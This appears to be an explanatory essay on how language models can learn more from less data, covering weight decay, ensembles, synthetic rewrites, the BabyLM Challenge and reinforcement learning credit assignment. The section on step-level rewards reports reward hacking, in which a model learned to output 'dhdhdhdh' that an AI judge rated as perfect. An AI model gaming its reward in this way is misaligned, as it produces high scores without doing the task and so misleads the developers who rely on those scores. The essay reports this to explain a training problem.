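A repeated pass takes as much computation as a pass over fresh text. If the team followed its rule of thumb of 16 passes for each member of the ensemble, the five models together took ten times as much computation as the single model. That is about 11,000 times as much as one pass by a 10-million-weight model, which is the right size for this much text under the rule of 20 tokens per weight. An ensemble also takes more computation to use, because every member has to process each request. The team reduced that computation by training one small model on the original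 data and text from an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83% of the improvement and took an eighth as much computation to run as the ensemble.

That small model reached a loss of 3.36. Under the older scaling law, an infinitely large model trained on 210 million words would reach about 3.70. The two figures come from different datasets, but they support the suspicion that the old curve reflects one way of training rather than a limit on what machines can learn from a given amount of text.

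In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added another kind of practice, in which the model predicts the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. This roughly doubles the computation in each training step and helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. They also tested a claim that diffusion language models, which are trained by filling in hidden tokens, learn more from limited text than ordinary models. With the usual weak weight decay, the diffusion model did better, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

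Developers can also create new text from old. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Training on a mix of the rewrites and the originals worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real data, and more rewrites seemed unlikely to add much. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

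The 32 rewrites come to about 3.7 billion tokens. Writing them took roughly nine times as much computation as one training pass over them, because the model that wrote them was much larger than the one that learned from them. The larger model was a version of Llama 3.1, which had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the real text in the experiment. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge that wasn't in that real text. Kim and colleagues argue from further experiments that such knowledge can't explain the whole gain. Their 2025 work supports this, since a 300-million-weight model improved when it trained on the real text plus text from another model of the same size that had trained only on that real text.

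| Method | Equivalent increase in data | Main computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong weight decay, one large model | 2.09 times | Eight passes with 1.4 billion weights |
| Strong weight decay, five large models | 3.75 times | About ten times the single model |
| Hidden tokens | 1.3 times | About twice the work per step |
| 32 rewrites of each document | 1.48 times | 3.7 billion tokens from a larger model |
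| 32 inserted explanations | 1.80 times | About 2.2 billion tokens from a larger model |

The comparisons for hidden tokens and synthetic text start from models that already use strong weight decay. If the gains from five models, hidden tokens and inserted explanations multiplied perfectly, data efficiency would improve by about 9 times. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims 10 times from an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total and 100 million tokens of text, but the result has not been peer-reviewed. These savings are large for a developer who is short of text, but small compared with the human advantage, which may be hundreds or thousands of times.

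Specialist training may save more data. Kim and colleagues started from a pretrained model with 3 billion weights and trained an ensemble of eight on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens. They report this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of the gain came from using smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, which the single model did not get, so the saving would probably be smaller in a fair comparison. Even the reduced dataset had about 19 times as many tokens as the number of words a person encounters by age 18.

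## Learning language from as much data as a child gets

Methods that use more computing power to learn from less text draw little on how people learn. A more direct test of human-like methods is to give a model about as much language as a child hears, then add something that children have and language models usually lack. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) mention sights and sounds that accompany the words, interaction with other people, and innate expectations about the structure of language. Many researchers have also tried a curriculum that puts simple language before difficult language. If any of these explains much of the human advantage, a model that has it should learn noticeably more from the same number of words.

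### The BabyLM Challenge

Linguists and computer scientists have run the BabyLM competition every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The larger limit comes from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Ten million words is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

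The organisers supply a suitable collection of text. In 2023, over half of it was transcribed or scripted speech, much of it from film subtitles, and only 5% was speech addressed to children. The share of speech addressed to children has since risen to more than a quarter.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, shows a model pairs of nearly identical sentences and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE, a set of comprehension tests, includes questions such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. The organisers let entrants fine-tune their models on examples of each GLUE task, because models this small did little better than chance without fine-tuning.

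Another test, MSGS, measures how a model generalises from ambiguous evidence. For example, the training data might label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The label could follow a grammatical rule (whether the sentence has an adjective) or a superficial one (whether it contains the word "the"). The test then presents "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked", and the model's answers show which rule it learned. A score of 100 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −100 means it always follows the superficial one.

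### Which entries won

A model called ELC-BERT won both tracks in 2023. The table compares it with the organisers' best ordinary model and with Llama 2, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. The overall score also includes some extra grammar questions.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 | 26 | 71 |
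| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85 | 78 | 47 | 74 |
| Best ordinary model | 100 million words | 75 | 70 | 13 | 60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80 | 74 | 29 | 66 |
| Best ordinary model | 10 million words | 63 | 62 | 10 | 50 |

ELC-BERT did better with 10 million words than the ordinary model did with 100 million, so on these tests its design cut the data needed by more than 90%. The design combines several recent refinements to the standard network and lets each layer draw on the outputs of all the layers before it, but nothing in it imitates children. Its developers also repeated the text far more often than a child would hear it, with over 450 passes through the larger collection and over 2,000 through the smaller one, compared with 20 for the ordinary model.

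ELC-BERT's win over Llama 2 is less impressive than it looks. MSGS counts for a fifth of the overall score, so the 21-point difference there contributes 4.2 points, more than ELC-BERT's entire lead. Llama 2 scored higher on GLUE even though it was only given examples in its input, while ELC-BERT was fine-tuned. The organisers also removed every question containing a word that appears fewer than twice in the 10-million-word collection, so Llama 2's much larger vocabulary did not raise its score.

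The grammar result is more solid. A model can learn to judge sentence pairs like these from 100 million words, and the best entry scored within about 3 points of people. Wilcox and the other organisers (2025) conclude that a human-scale dataset is enough for robust linguistic generalisations, but that no one has yet achieved this "through cognitively plausible mechanisms".

GPT-BERT, which learns both by filling in hidden words and by predicting the next one, won the 2024 challenge. Entries that used more computing power tended to do better that year, so the organisers introduced a limit of roughly ten passes through the data. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report results under this limit. They retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline for the 2025 entrants, and its best version trained on 100 million words averaged 63.0 on the language tasks.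 The winning entry, a diffusion model, scored lower, at 58.4.

With 10 million words, the 2025 winner scored 58.3 and GPT-BERT 57.3. The winner's training method kept hiding the words the model predicted least accurately. This somewhat resembles a person practising what they keep getting wrong, but the gain was only one point.

For 2026 the organisers added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe an entry that ranked first in this track when they submitted it, 11 points above the standard model they started from. They used a large language model to summarise and translate the English training text, made the network bigger, and split its input into individual characters instead of words or parts of words. None of these changes makes the learner more like a child, and some of the improvement may come from the language model's own training, as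 with the rewritten web documents.

### Simple language first

Curricula were the most popular idea in 2023, when 13 of the 31 teams tried one. Some teams sorted sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, and others started the model with a small vocabulary and enlarged it. Most found no consistent improvement. One team tested a range of curricula against careful controls and won an award for its negative result. Curricula were again the most common approach in 2025, but the best entries again mostly changed the architecture or the training objective.

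The one notable success was the Contextualizer, which trained on one source of text at a time and scored 73 overall in 2023, just behind ELC-BERT. But it also cut the text into chunks and recombined them in 40 different ways, which worked better than training on the original passages 40 times, so the order of the material may have had little to do with its score.

Simplified speech may still help children despite these failures, because parents can adjust what they say to what a child has just understood, while most of these curricula followed a fixed measure of difficulty. But Warstadt and colleagues cite research showing that the amount of speech addressed to children varies by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups. Since children in all of these groups learn to talk, a large amount of such speech can't be essential.

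Whether speech addressed to children helps a model depends on the test. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) compares small French and English models and reports that such speech improved grammar judgements in models trained on one language. Training on Wikipedia was consistently better for tasks that depend on meaning. Edman and Fraser note that other BabyLM participants found that some of the child-appropriate text lowered their models' scores on standard tests.

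### Pictures and conversation

Adding images has not helped BabyLM entries much. In 2024, no entry in the image track beat the organisers' own models. In 2025, the track received one entry, which averaged 49.0 on the language tasks, compared with 54.7 and 55.8 for the organisers' two models.

Those two models provide a better comparison. Half their training text came with pictures, and they were trained on a billion words in total, counting repeats. The organisers trained GPT-2, an older design, on the same number of words using text alone, and it averaged 55.4. The pictures therefore made almost no visible difference. The comparison isn't clean, because the networks had different designs and the illustrated half of the text was captions, which may teach less grammar than stories and conversation do.

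The competition's rules may also have limited these models' performance. Entrants received images that another network had already converted into numbers, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that training the vision and language parts together might work better. They also gave an award to a workshop paper whose model beat the organisers' image models, partly by controlling its use of visual information separately for each token.

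The 2025 round also let models learn by interacting with a teacher, usually a version of Meta's Llama 3. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and the teacher scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Those scores served as rewards for reinforcement learning. The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly more than the organisers' own interactive model, which averaged 54.1 and had a teacher that rewrote its text. Both did worse than GPT-2, which was trained only on existing text, without a teacher.

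*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes an entry that came closer to a child's experience by combining dialogue with reinforcement learning. Its best version scored 56% on the BLiMP grammar test, not far above guessing, while the standard model scored 72%. But it was better at tracking which objects were in which box, scoring 36% against 28%. The model may have learned something from conversation that grammar tests don't measure, although a single difference this small is weak evidence.

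In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that the image and interaction tracks attracted too few entries to continue separately, and that no interactive entry had outperformed the entries in the Strict track. Entrants can still use images or a teacher, but they now compete with models trained only on text.

### Words through one child's eyes

Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a toddler sees. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead used recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings provided 61 hours of video with speech, which is less than 1% of the child's waking hours in that period if he was awake for 12 hours a day.

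The model consists of two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a transcript of what someone said at that moment. Training adjusts both networks so that a frame and the words spoken with it get similar numbers, while mismatched frames and words get different ones. Someone may say "ball" while a ball, a rug and a dog are all in view, but over many scenes where the word is used, a ball is present more consistently than a rug or a dog. The model has no built-in grammar and no special rule for learning words.

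This was enough for the model to match many words to the right things in the child's everyday surroundings. Vong and colleagues also report that it could apply words to new examples of those things. It made some mistakes, and Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, notes that it did poorly at naming objects in unfamiliar scenes.

The study is good evidence that a general learning method can pick up the names of visible things from a small part of one child's experience, which weakens the claim that children must have innate rules for this task. It is much weaker evidence about language as a whole, since a word like "tomorrow" has no visible counterpart and the model didn't have to learn to form sentences. The model also received the speech as text, so it never had to find the words in a stream of sound, as the child did. Although the model was passive, the recordings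 gave it some of the benefit of the child's choices, because he turned his head towards things that interested him and the people around him could talk about what he was looking at.

Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, said in Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise meaningfully. That is plausible for learning the names of common objects, but the experiment didn't test most of what large models do.

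The results from the head camera and the BabyLM image track are compatible. Text alone can't show what a ball looks like, so a learner needs images to pick one out in a test. Images may still help little with judging whether a sentence is grammatical, because text contains most of the evidence for that.

### What small models and written tests could miss

These experiments can show that a set of ingredients is enough for a task, or that an ingredient doesn't help a particular learner on a particular test. But they can't show how children learn language, because children don't learn grammar the way ELC-BERT did.

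The competition may be badly suited to detecting the benefits of human-like methods. The tests for its main tracks use only text, including the 2026 tests listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), so a model that had learned from pictures what cups are for might get no credit for it. Social experience might also teach a model to work out what a speaker implies but does not say. Charpentier and colleagues gave an award to a paper that tested this skill directly and found that models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

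The small training set is also a problem because it makes in-context learning unreliable. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism needed for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child can use a correction in the next sentence, but a correction affects a BabyLM model only after its weights are updated. Interaction might therefore be much more useful to a model that has already learned to adapt quickly.

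One reply is that people need so many fewer words than models to learn language that the main reason ought to leave some trace even on imperfect tests. Since 2025 the organisers have also tested for human-like behaviour directly, by checking whether a model gives low probability to the words people read slowly, whether it adds the same endings to invented words as people do, and whether it learns words in the same order as children. On the combined measure, the winning interactive model scored 20.8, while one version of GPT-BERT, which was trained on text without interaction, scored 26.5.

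That measure is too unstable to settle the argument. Two versions of the entry that hid the hardest words scored nearly the same on the language tasks (58.0 and 58.3) but very differently on human-likeness (26.7 and 8.4). *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* found that, for its own models, the comparison with the age at which children learn words was based on one to five words.

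After three rounds, changes to the architecture and training objective have a much better record than curricula, pictures or conversation. The evidence is strongest against sorting text from easy to hard, which many teams have tried, and weaker against pictures and conversation, because few teams have tried them and the available methods were crude. A participant in the 2024 round took a more favourable view in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, writing that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning, which may be true of individual entries.

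A leading AI company also can't learn from these results what would help a model trained on trillions of tokens. BabyLM's organisers hope that small experiments will produce techniques that still work at larger scales, but a technique's benefit at 100 million words could shrink as more text supplies the same information. It could also grow if a larger model can make better use of a picture or a correction. Researchers could test this by training matched models with and without the technique on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion words, and measuring whether the difference between them widens or narrows.

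## Reinforcement learning and what can be learned from one attempt

Pictures, conversation and simple language have done little to improve small language models, but the comparison with people is more justified in reinforcement learning. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning or code and then learn from a single number that records whether it passed or failed. A person who fails at the same problem usually has some idea of what went wrong.

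### From one result to an update

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. The policy is how the model chooses the next token, and the gradient shows how to change the weights to make rewarded choices more probable. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train its reasoning model R1. As in Olmo 3's training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the update favours the rollouts that score above the group's average. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation (how much the rewards vary). The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of the rollout's tokens.

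Suppose that one of eight rollouts is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The advantages are then

correct rollout: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

each failed rollout: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the correct rollout contains 5,000 tokens, the update favours all 5,000, including those spent on a wrong idea that the model later abandoned. In a failed rollout, every token gets −0.38, even if the only mistake is in the last line. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

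Mistakes in assigning credit tend to cancel out over many rollouts, because an irrelevant phrase appears about equally often in successes and failures, while a useful step appears more often in successes. But the averaging is slow. If a step raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, it takes about 1,600 rollouts, half with the step and half without, for the difference to reach two standard errors. The same rollouts can test many steps at once, so the method is more efficient than this figure suggests.

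*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero, an experimental version that skipped fine-tuning, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at every step. That comes to 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### How little a pass or a fail conveys

Information theory puts a limit on what a model can learn from one result. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, one result conveys on average

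H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

When 1% of rollouts succeed, a success conveys 6.6 bits and a failure only about 0.014 bits, because failure was already likely. The average is 0.08 bits per rollout. Low success rates also leave many groups of rollouts with no successes, and every advantage in those groups is zero.

| Success rate | Average information per rollout | Chance that eight rollouts all get the same reward |
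| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 12.5% | 0.54 bits | 34% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 99% |

Pretraining provides far more information than reinforcement learning for the same amount of computation. If a model gives the right next token a probability of 1%, seeing that token conveys 6.6 bits. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate over 10,000 tokens on a reasoning problem, or perhaps a million on a long software task, to gain at most one bit. Ord concludes that the move to reinforcement learning has reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

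Patel made a similar argument in 2025, with more emphasis on the success rate. He concluded that pretraining first has to get a model to succeed reasonably often. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that disputes much of the pessimism about reinforcement learning, accepts this part of his argument.

Ord describes his figures as upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information in a token, and some of that information, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is hardly worth learning. A task that awards partial marks can convey more than one bit.

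R1-Zero's score rose by 62 points, although its 5.3 million results conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte, excluding a second reward for correct formatting. This is less surprising if pretraining had already given the model many ways of tackling a problem, since ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 alternatives. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how useful the training is for a given task.

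Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning succeeds by teaching narrow skills in depth, though it adds little breadth. He points to DeepMind's Atari agents, for which training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Language models, however, start with much more general knowledge than those agents had.

### What a person gets from one failure

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that reinforcement learning is "terrible", but that everything before it was much worse. He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then reinforces everything the model did in those three attempts, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He said that a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and would review a solution after finding it to see which parts had gone well and which had not.

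Training that uses only pass or fail discards information a student could learn from. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that crashes with a message saying it divided by zero on line 73, along with the input that caused the crash. The trainer would reduce the whole message to a 0, while a student would look at line 73, see where the zero came from, and perhaps remember to check for zeros next time.

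People also learn things that aren't directly connected to the final result. Patel gave the example of a woman who starts a business and finds out after ten years whether it succeeded. By then, whatever the outcome, she has learned a great deal about customers, suppliers and her own mistakes. Part of this is knowledge of how the world responds to her actions, which would help her plan her next business.

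One attempt can also teach people the wrong lesson. A founder may credit her judgement for a success that was really luck, and she can't easily discover the mistake without other attempts to compare it with. People also need some prior knowledge to learn much from an error message. The message helps the student because she already knows what division is and how programs run, but it would have meant little to her in her first week.

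Language models have much of this knowledge too. They can usually explain an error message, and R1-Zero learned during training to stop in the middle of a solution, write "wait" and check its work. So the model can often find the faulty step, but GRPO's update doesn't use this ability and gives the faulty step and its correction the same advantage.

### Judging progress before the end

One remedy is to estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends, using a value function, which is a learned estimate of the reward that a learner can expect from its present position. Sutskever explained the idea to Patel in the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without having to finish the game. Similarly, a model that spends a thousand steps on an unpromising approach could learn from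 this as soon as it gives up, and be less likely to choose that approach next time.

Suppose a value function gives a model a 50% chance of solving a problem at the start, 70% after it chooses a good method and 10% after it makes a sign error. The attempt then fails. The credit for each part is the change in the estimate:

choosing the method: 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2

making the sign error: 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6

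everything after that: 0 − 0.1 = −0.1

These add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the first estimate. If half of a group's rollouts succeed, subtracting the group's average reward gives every token in a failed rollout the same −0.5, while the value function assigns most of the penalty to the sign error.

GRPO drops the value function that its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains alongside the model, usually as a second network of about the same size. According to *DeepSeekMath*, training this function takes a lot of memory and computation, and its estimates are hard to get right at every token when only the last one receives a reward. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward, which amounts to a value estimate only for the start of the problem. Getting later estimates the same way would take much more computation. For example, to finish a solution eight times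 from each of 100 intermediate points, the model would have to write 800 more endings.

Patel put another difficulty with value functions to Sutskever. Programmers often pursue a wrong idea, then go back and change something, so it is hard to predict the outcome from a half-finished attempt. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning" and thought value functions would come into use. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that researchers have tried them on language models and found that they do worse than GRPO. Neither source gives measurements, so it remains unclear whether value functions would be worth using in language models. Sutskever himself claims only that a value function makes learning faster, and thinks anything achieved with one is possible without it.

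### Emotion as a value function

Sutskever suspects that people's value function depends on emotions, in a way set by evolution. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever told this story from memory and gave no source. It resembles the case of "Elliot", a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. A tumour and the operation to remove it had damaged Elliot's frontal lobes. Cases like this are weak evidence for adding value functions to AI. The damaged areas also help with planning, so we can't be sure that the loss of emotion caused the bad decisions. The story is also about how a person chooses between options, while the argument for using value functions in training depends on how quickly a learner improves.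 The story shows that someone can do well on tests and still be unable to run their own life, which is close to Sutskever's complaint about AI models.

He also thinks emotions are useful because they are simple, and simple signals work in a wide range of situations. But he admits they can mislead, as hunger does where food is plentiful. A value function for AI would mislead in the same way if its developers fixed it in advance and conditions then changed.

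### Rewarding each step

Another remedy is to have a second model score each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that adjusts these scores for the group's average and spread, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have adjusted scores of +1, −0.5 and −1.2, their tokens get advantages of −0.7, −1.7 and −1.2. The good first step still gets a negative advantage because the later steps scored badly, but it is less than half the size of the second step's.

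DeepSeek's team tried step-level rewards early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether it is right. Using a model as the judge also leads to reward hacking, in which the learner finds ways to score well without doing the task, and developers have to keep retraining the judge.

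Karpathy gave Patel an example of reward hacking. A model was learning mathematics from rewards assigned by a second language model, the judge, when the first model's score suddenly jumped to 100%. Its solutions started out sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as perfect. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other blind spots. He thinks this kind of reward may work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

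Value functions have some protection against this. In the worked example, the credits always add up to the real final reward minus the first estimate, so if one step gets too much credit, later steps get less. Continued training on real results also corrects the estimates. A separate judge that scores each step has no such link to the result unless the developers add one. Teachers face a similar problem when pupils learn to write whatever earns marks for working, but a teacher will not give full marks to nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh".

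### Learning from written feedback

A model that can read an error message may not need a score for each step. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. The program runs the model on a few examples and collects its reasoning, the results and any written feedback, such as compiler errors. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. If the new version does better on the same examples, the program keeps it for further rounds. It keeps instructions that do best on at least one example, even if their average is lower, so that a useful lesson isn't lost early.

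In one task, the model had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first result. The original instructions were a single line. The final ones included advice to name the region in the query if the question asks for the population of a whole region but the summary describes one small parish. GRPO would need many rollouts to reinforce a habit that these instructions describe in a sentence or two.

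Across six tasks, including mathematics, fact-checking and following precise instructions, GEPA scored 6% higher than GRPO on average and up to 20% higher. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, while GEPA used as few as about 700, or 35 times fewer. The largest reduction in rollouts and the largest gain in score may not have come from the same task.

Better instructions can only bring out what the model can already do, and the model has to process the longer text every time it is used afterward. The count of rollouts also leaves out the computation needed to read the feedback and rewrite the instructions. But the method suits companies that use a model whose weights they can't change, and a person can easily check the lesson.

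Hübotter's team puts the lesson into the weights. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses the same model as student and teacher. The student writes an answer. The teacher then sees the question and the feedback, and calculates how probable each token of the student's answer would have been with that information. It doesn't write a new answer. The advantage of a token is

log (probability with the feedback / probability without it).

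If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the feedback lowers it to 0.1, the advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. A token whose probability doesn't change has an advantage of zero. In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher gave a lower probability to the part of the code that set the end of the range and changed little else.

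The researchers tested SDPO on 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with a model of 8 billion weights:

| Training | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers written with the help of feedback | 42.7% |
| SDPO | 48.8% |

SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. When the researchers averaged its advantages over each rollout, so that every token in the rollout got the same credit as in GRPO, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. Better information and more precise credit therefore both helped.

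The student did best when its teacher saw both the program's output, including error messages, and a correct solution from another of the student's rollouts. After 60 training steps it scored 48.3%, compared with 39.9% when the teacher saw only the output and 42.6% when it saw only the solution. Much of the gain therefore came from comparing several attempts, which a person learning from a single failure can't do. The models also practised on the same problems used for the final score, with half of the tests visible during practice. This was equally true for GRPO, but the result doesn't show how well the lessons carry over to new problems.

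Hübotter and colleagues also tried SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an attempt was right or wrong. The teacher compared each failed rollout with a successful one. SDPO averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO, but most of that lead came from one model's results in chemistry. Without those results, the lead shrinks to about one point, and GRPO did better in three of the ten comparisons.

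SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its gain over GRPO was larger for bigger models, and a model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the model rewrites its answer after a critique and then trains to produce the improved answer without the critique. Both approaches turn the model's existing ability to use feedback within a conversation into a lasting improvement.

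### Corrections from a better model

On-policy distillation trains a model, called the student, using feedback from a stronger model. The student writes its own answer, and at every token the stronger model supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards these. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore provides 10,000 corrections instead of one result for the whole answer.

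In ordinary distillation, the student model learns to copy answers that a stronger model wrote. These answers don't show what to do after one of the student's own mistakes, because the stronger model doesn't make them. Similarly, a teacher can address a pupil's actual errors by marking the pupil's essay line by line, but not by handing out a sample essay.

The SDPO experiments test this difference indirectly. Fine-tuning on complete answers that the teacher had written with feedback brought the student to 42.7%, while correcting the student's own answers brought it to 48.8%. Fine-tuning also needed twice as many generated answers. Both teachers were versions of the student, so the result may not hold for a much stronger teacher. However, it is consistent with the results for Olmo 3, whose average score fell when its developers continued fine-tuning it on a larger model's answers.

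The obvious limit is the need for a better model to learn from. A small company can use a leading laboratory's model if it has access to the probabilities, but the leading laboratory has no better model to use. Hübotter's team presents SDPO as a way around this, with feedback replacing the stronger teacher. People at the frontier of a subject have the same problem, since no teacher knows the answer and they have to rely on experiments and criticism.

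### Where these ideas came from

Value functions have the best claim to come from the study of animal learning. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a noise, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned little about the light because the shock no longer surprised them. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule that an animal's expectation changes in proportion to the difference between what it gets and what it expected.

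Their rule treated each trial as a single event. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to expectations that change from moment to moment, in what they called temporal-difference learning. The learner compares each prediction with the next one:

error = reward now + discounted prediction at the next moment − prediction at this moment

The discount makes later rewards count for slightly less. With no discount and no reward until the end, this rule gives the −0.6 for the sign error. A learner can use the prediction error to improve both its predictions and its actions, so it doesn't have to wait for the final result to learn. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used the method to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best human players.

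In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the error in temporal-difference learning closely matches the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Schultz had recorded these neurons in monkeys. They fired when a monkey got juice it didn't expect. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired in response to the light instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, their activity dropped. Neuroscientists still argue about what else dopamine does, but the match is one of the best between an algorithm and the brain.

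So the study of animal behaviour contributed to a useful algorithm, which worked before there was evidence for it from neurons. Psychology wasn't the only source, since Arthur Samuel had written a draughts program in the 1950s that adjusted its estimate of a position to agree with its estimates of later ones. Research on trial and error in animals also contributed to policy gradients, which Karpathy finds so unlike human learning, and the algorithm is one of the remedies for the crudeness of that method.

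The newer remedies owe less to the comparison with human learning. Agrawal and colleagues published their work on written feedback three months before Karpathy's interview, and their argument rests on language models' ability to read their own records. Hübotter's team starts from the information lost when feedback is reduced to a single number, and on-policy distillation grew out of work on training one network from another. An engineer who noticed that the training program was discarding error messages could have looked for a remedy without thinking about people. The human comparison made the fault easy to see, and it shows that a learner can get much more from one attempt. But it doesn't explain how to stop a model from exploiting its judge's mistakes, the problem that made DeepSeek's step-level rewards fail.

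### More rollouts instead of better feedback

A developer with enough computing power might ignore all this, because learning from results alone has worked so well. R1-Zero improved greatly without a value function, step-level rewards or written feedback. In July 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* still pointed to growing success with simple methods. The post, which its author calls speculative, argues that a reward conveys few bits but all of them concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it. This would explain why a model sometimes improves strongly in as few as ten training steps.

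The argument is plausible, but at R1-Zero's rate, ten training steps would take 5,120 rollouts, far more than any person would make. The post also says that reinforcement learning beats repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers. In Hübotter's experiment, fine-tuning did slightly better than GRPO, though the model had feedback to help it write the answers it was fine-tuned on. The success of commercial models doesn't settle the matter, because their developers rarely say how they train them. Karpathy believed that many laboratories were already trying language models as judges of partial solutions.

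More computing power helps least when a model almost never succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues chose some LiveCodeBench problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, which means fewer than one attempt in 2,000 succeeded. GRPO has nothing to learn from until the first success. SDPO could learn from the error messages before then, and found solutions with about a third as many attempts. Developers can also get around the problem by first training the model on similar examples, though someone has to supply them. The blog post uses this to explain why the training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning is becoming more important.

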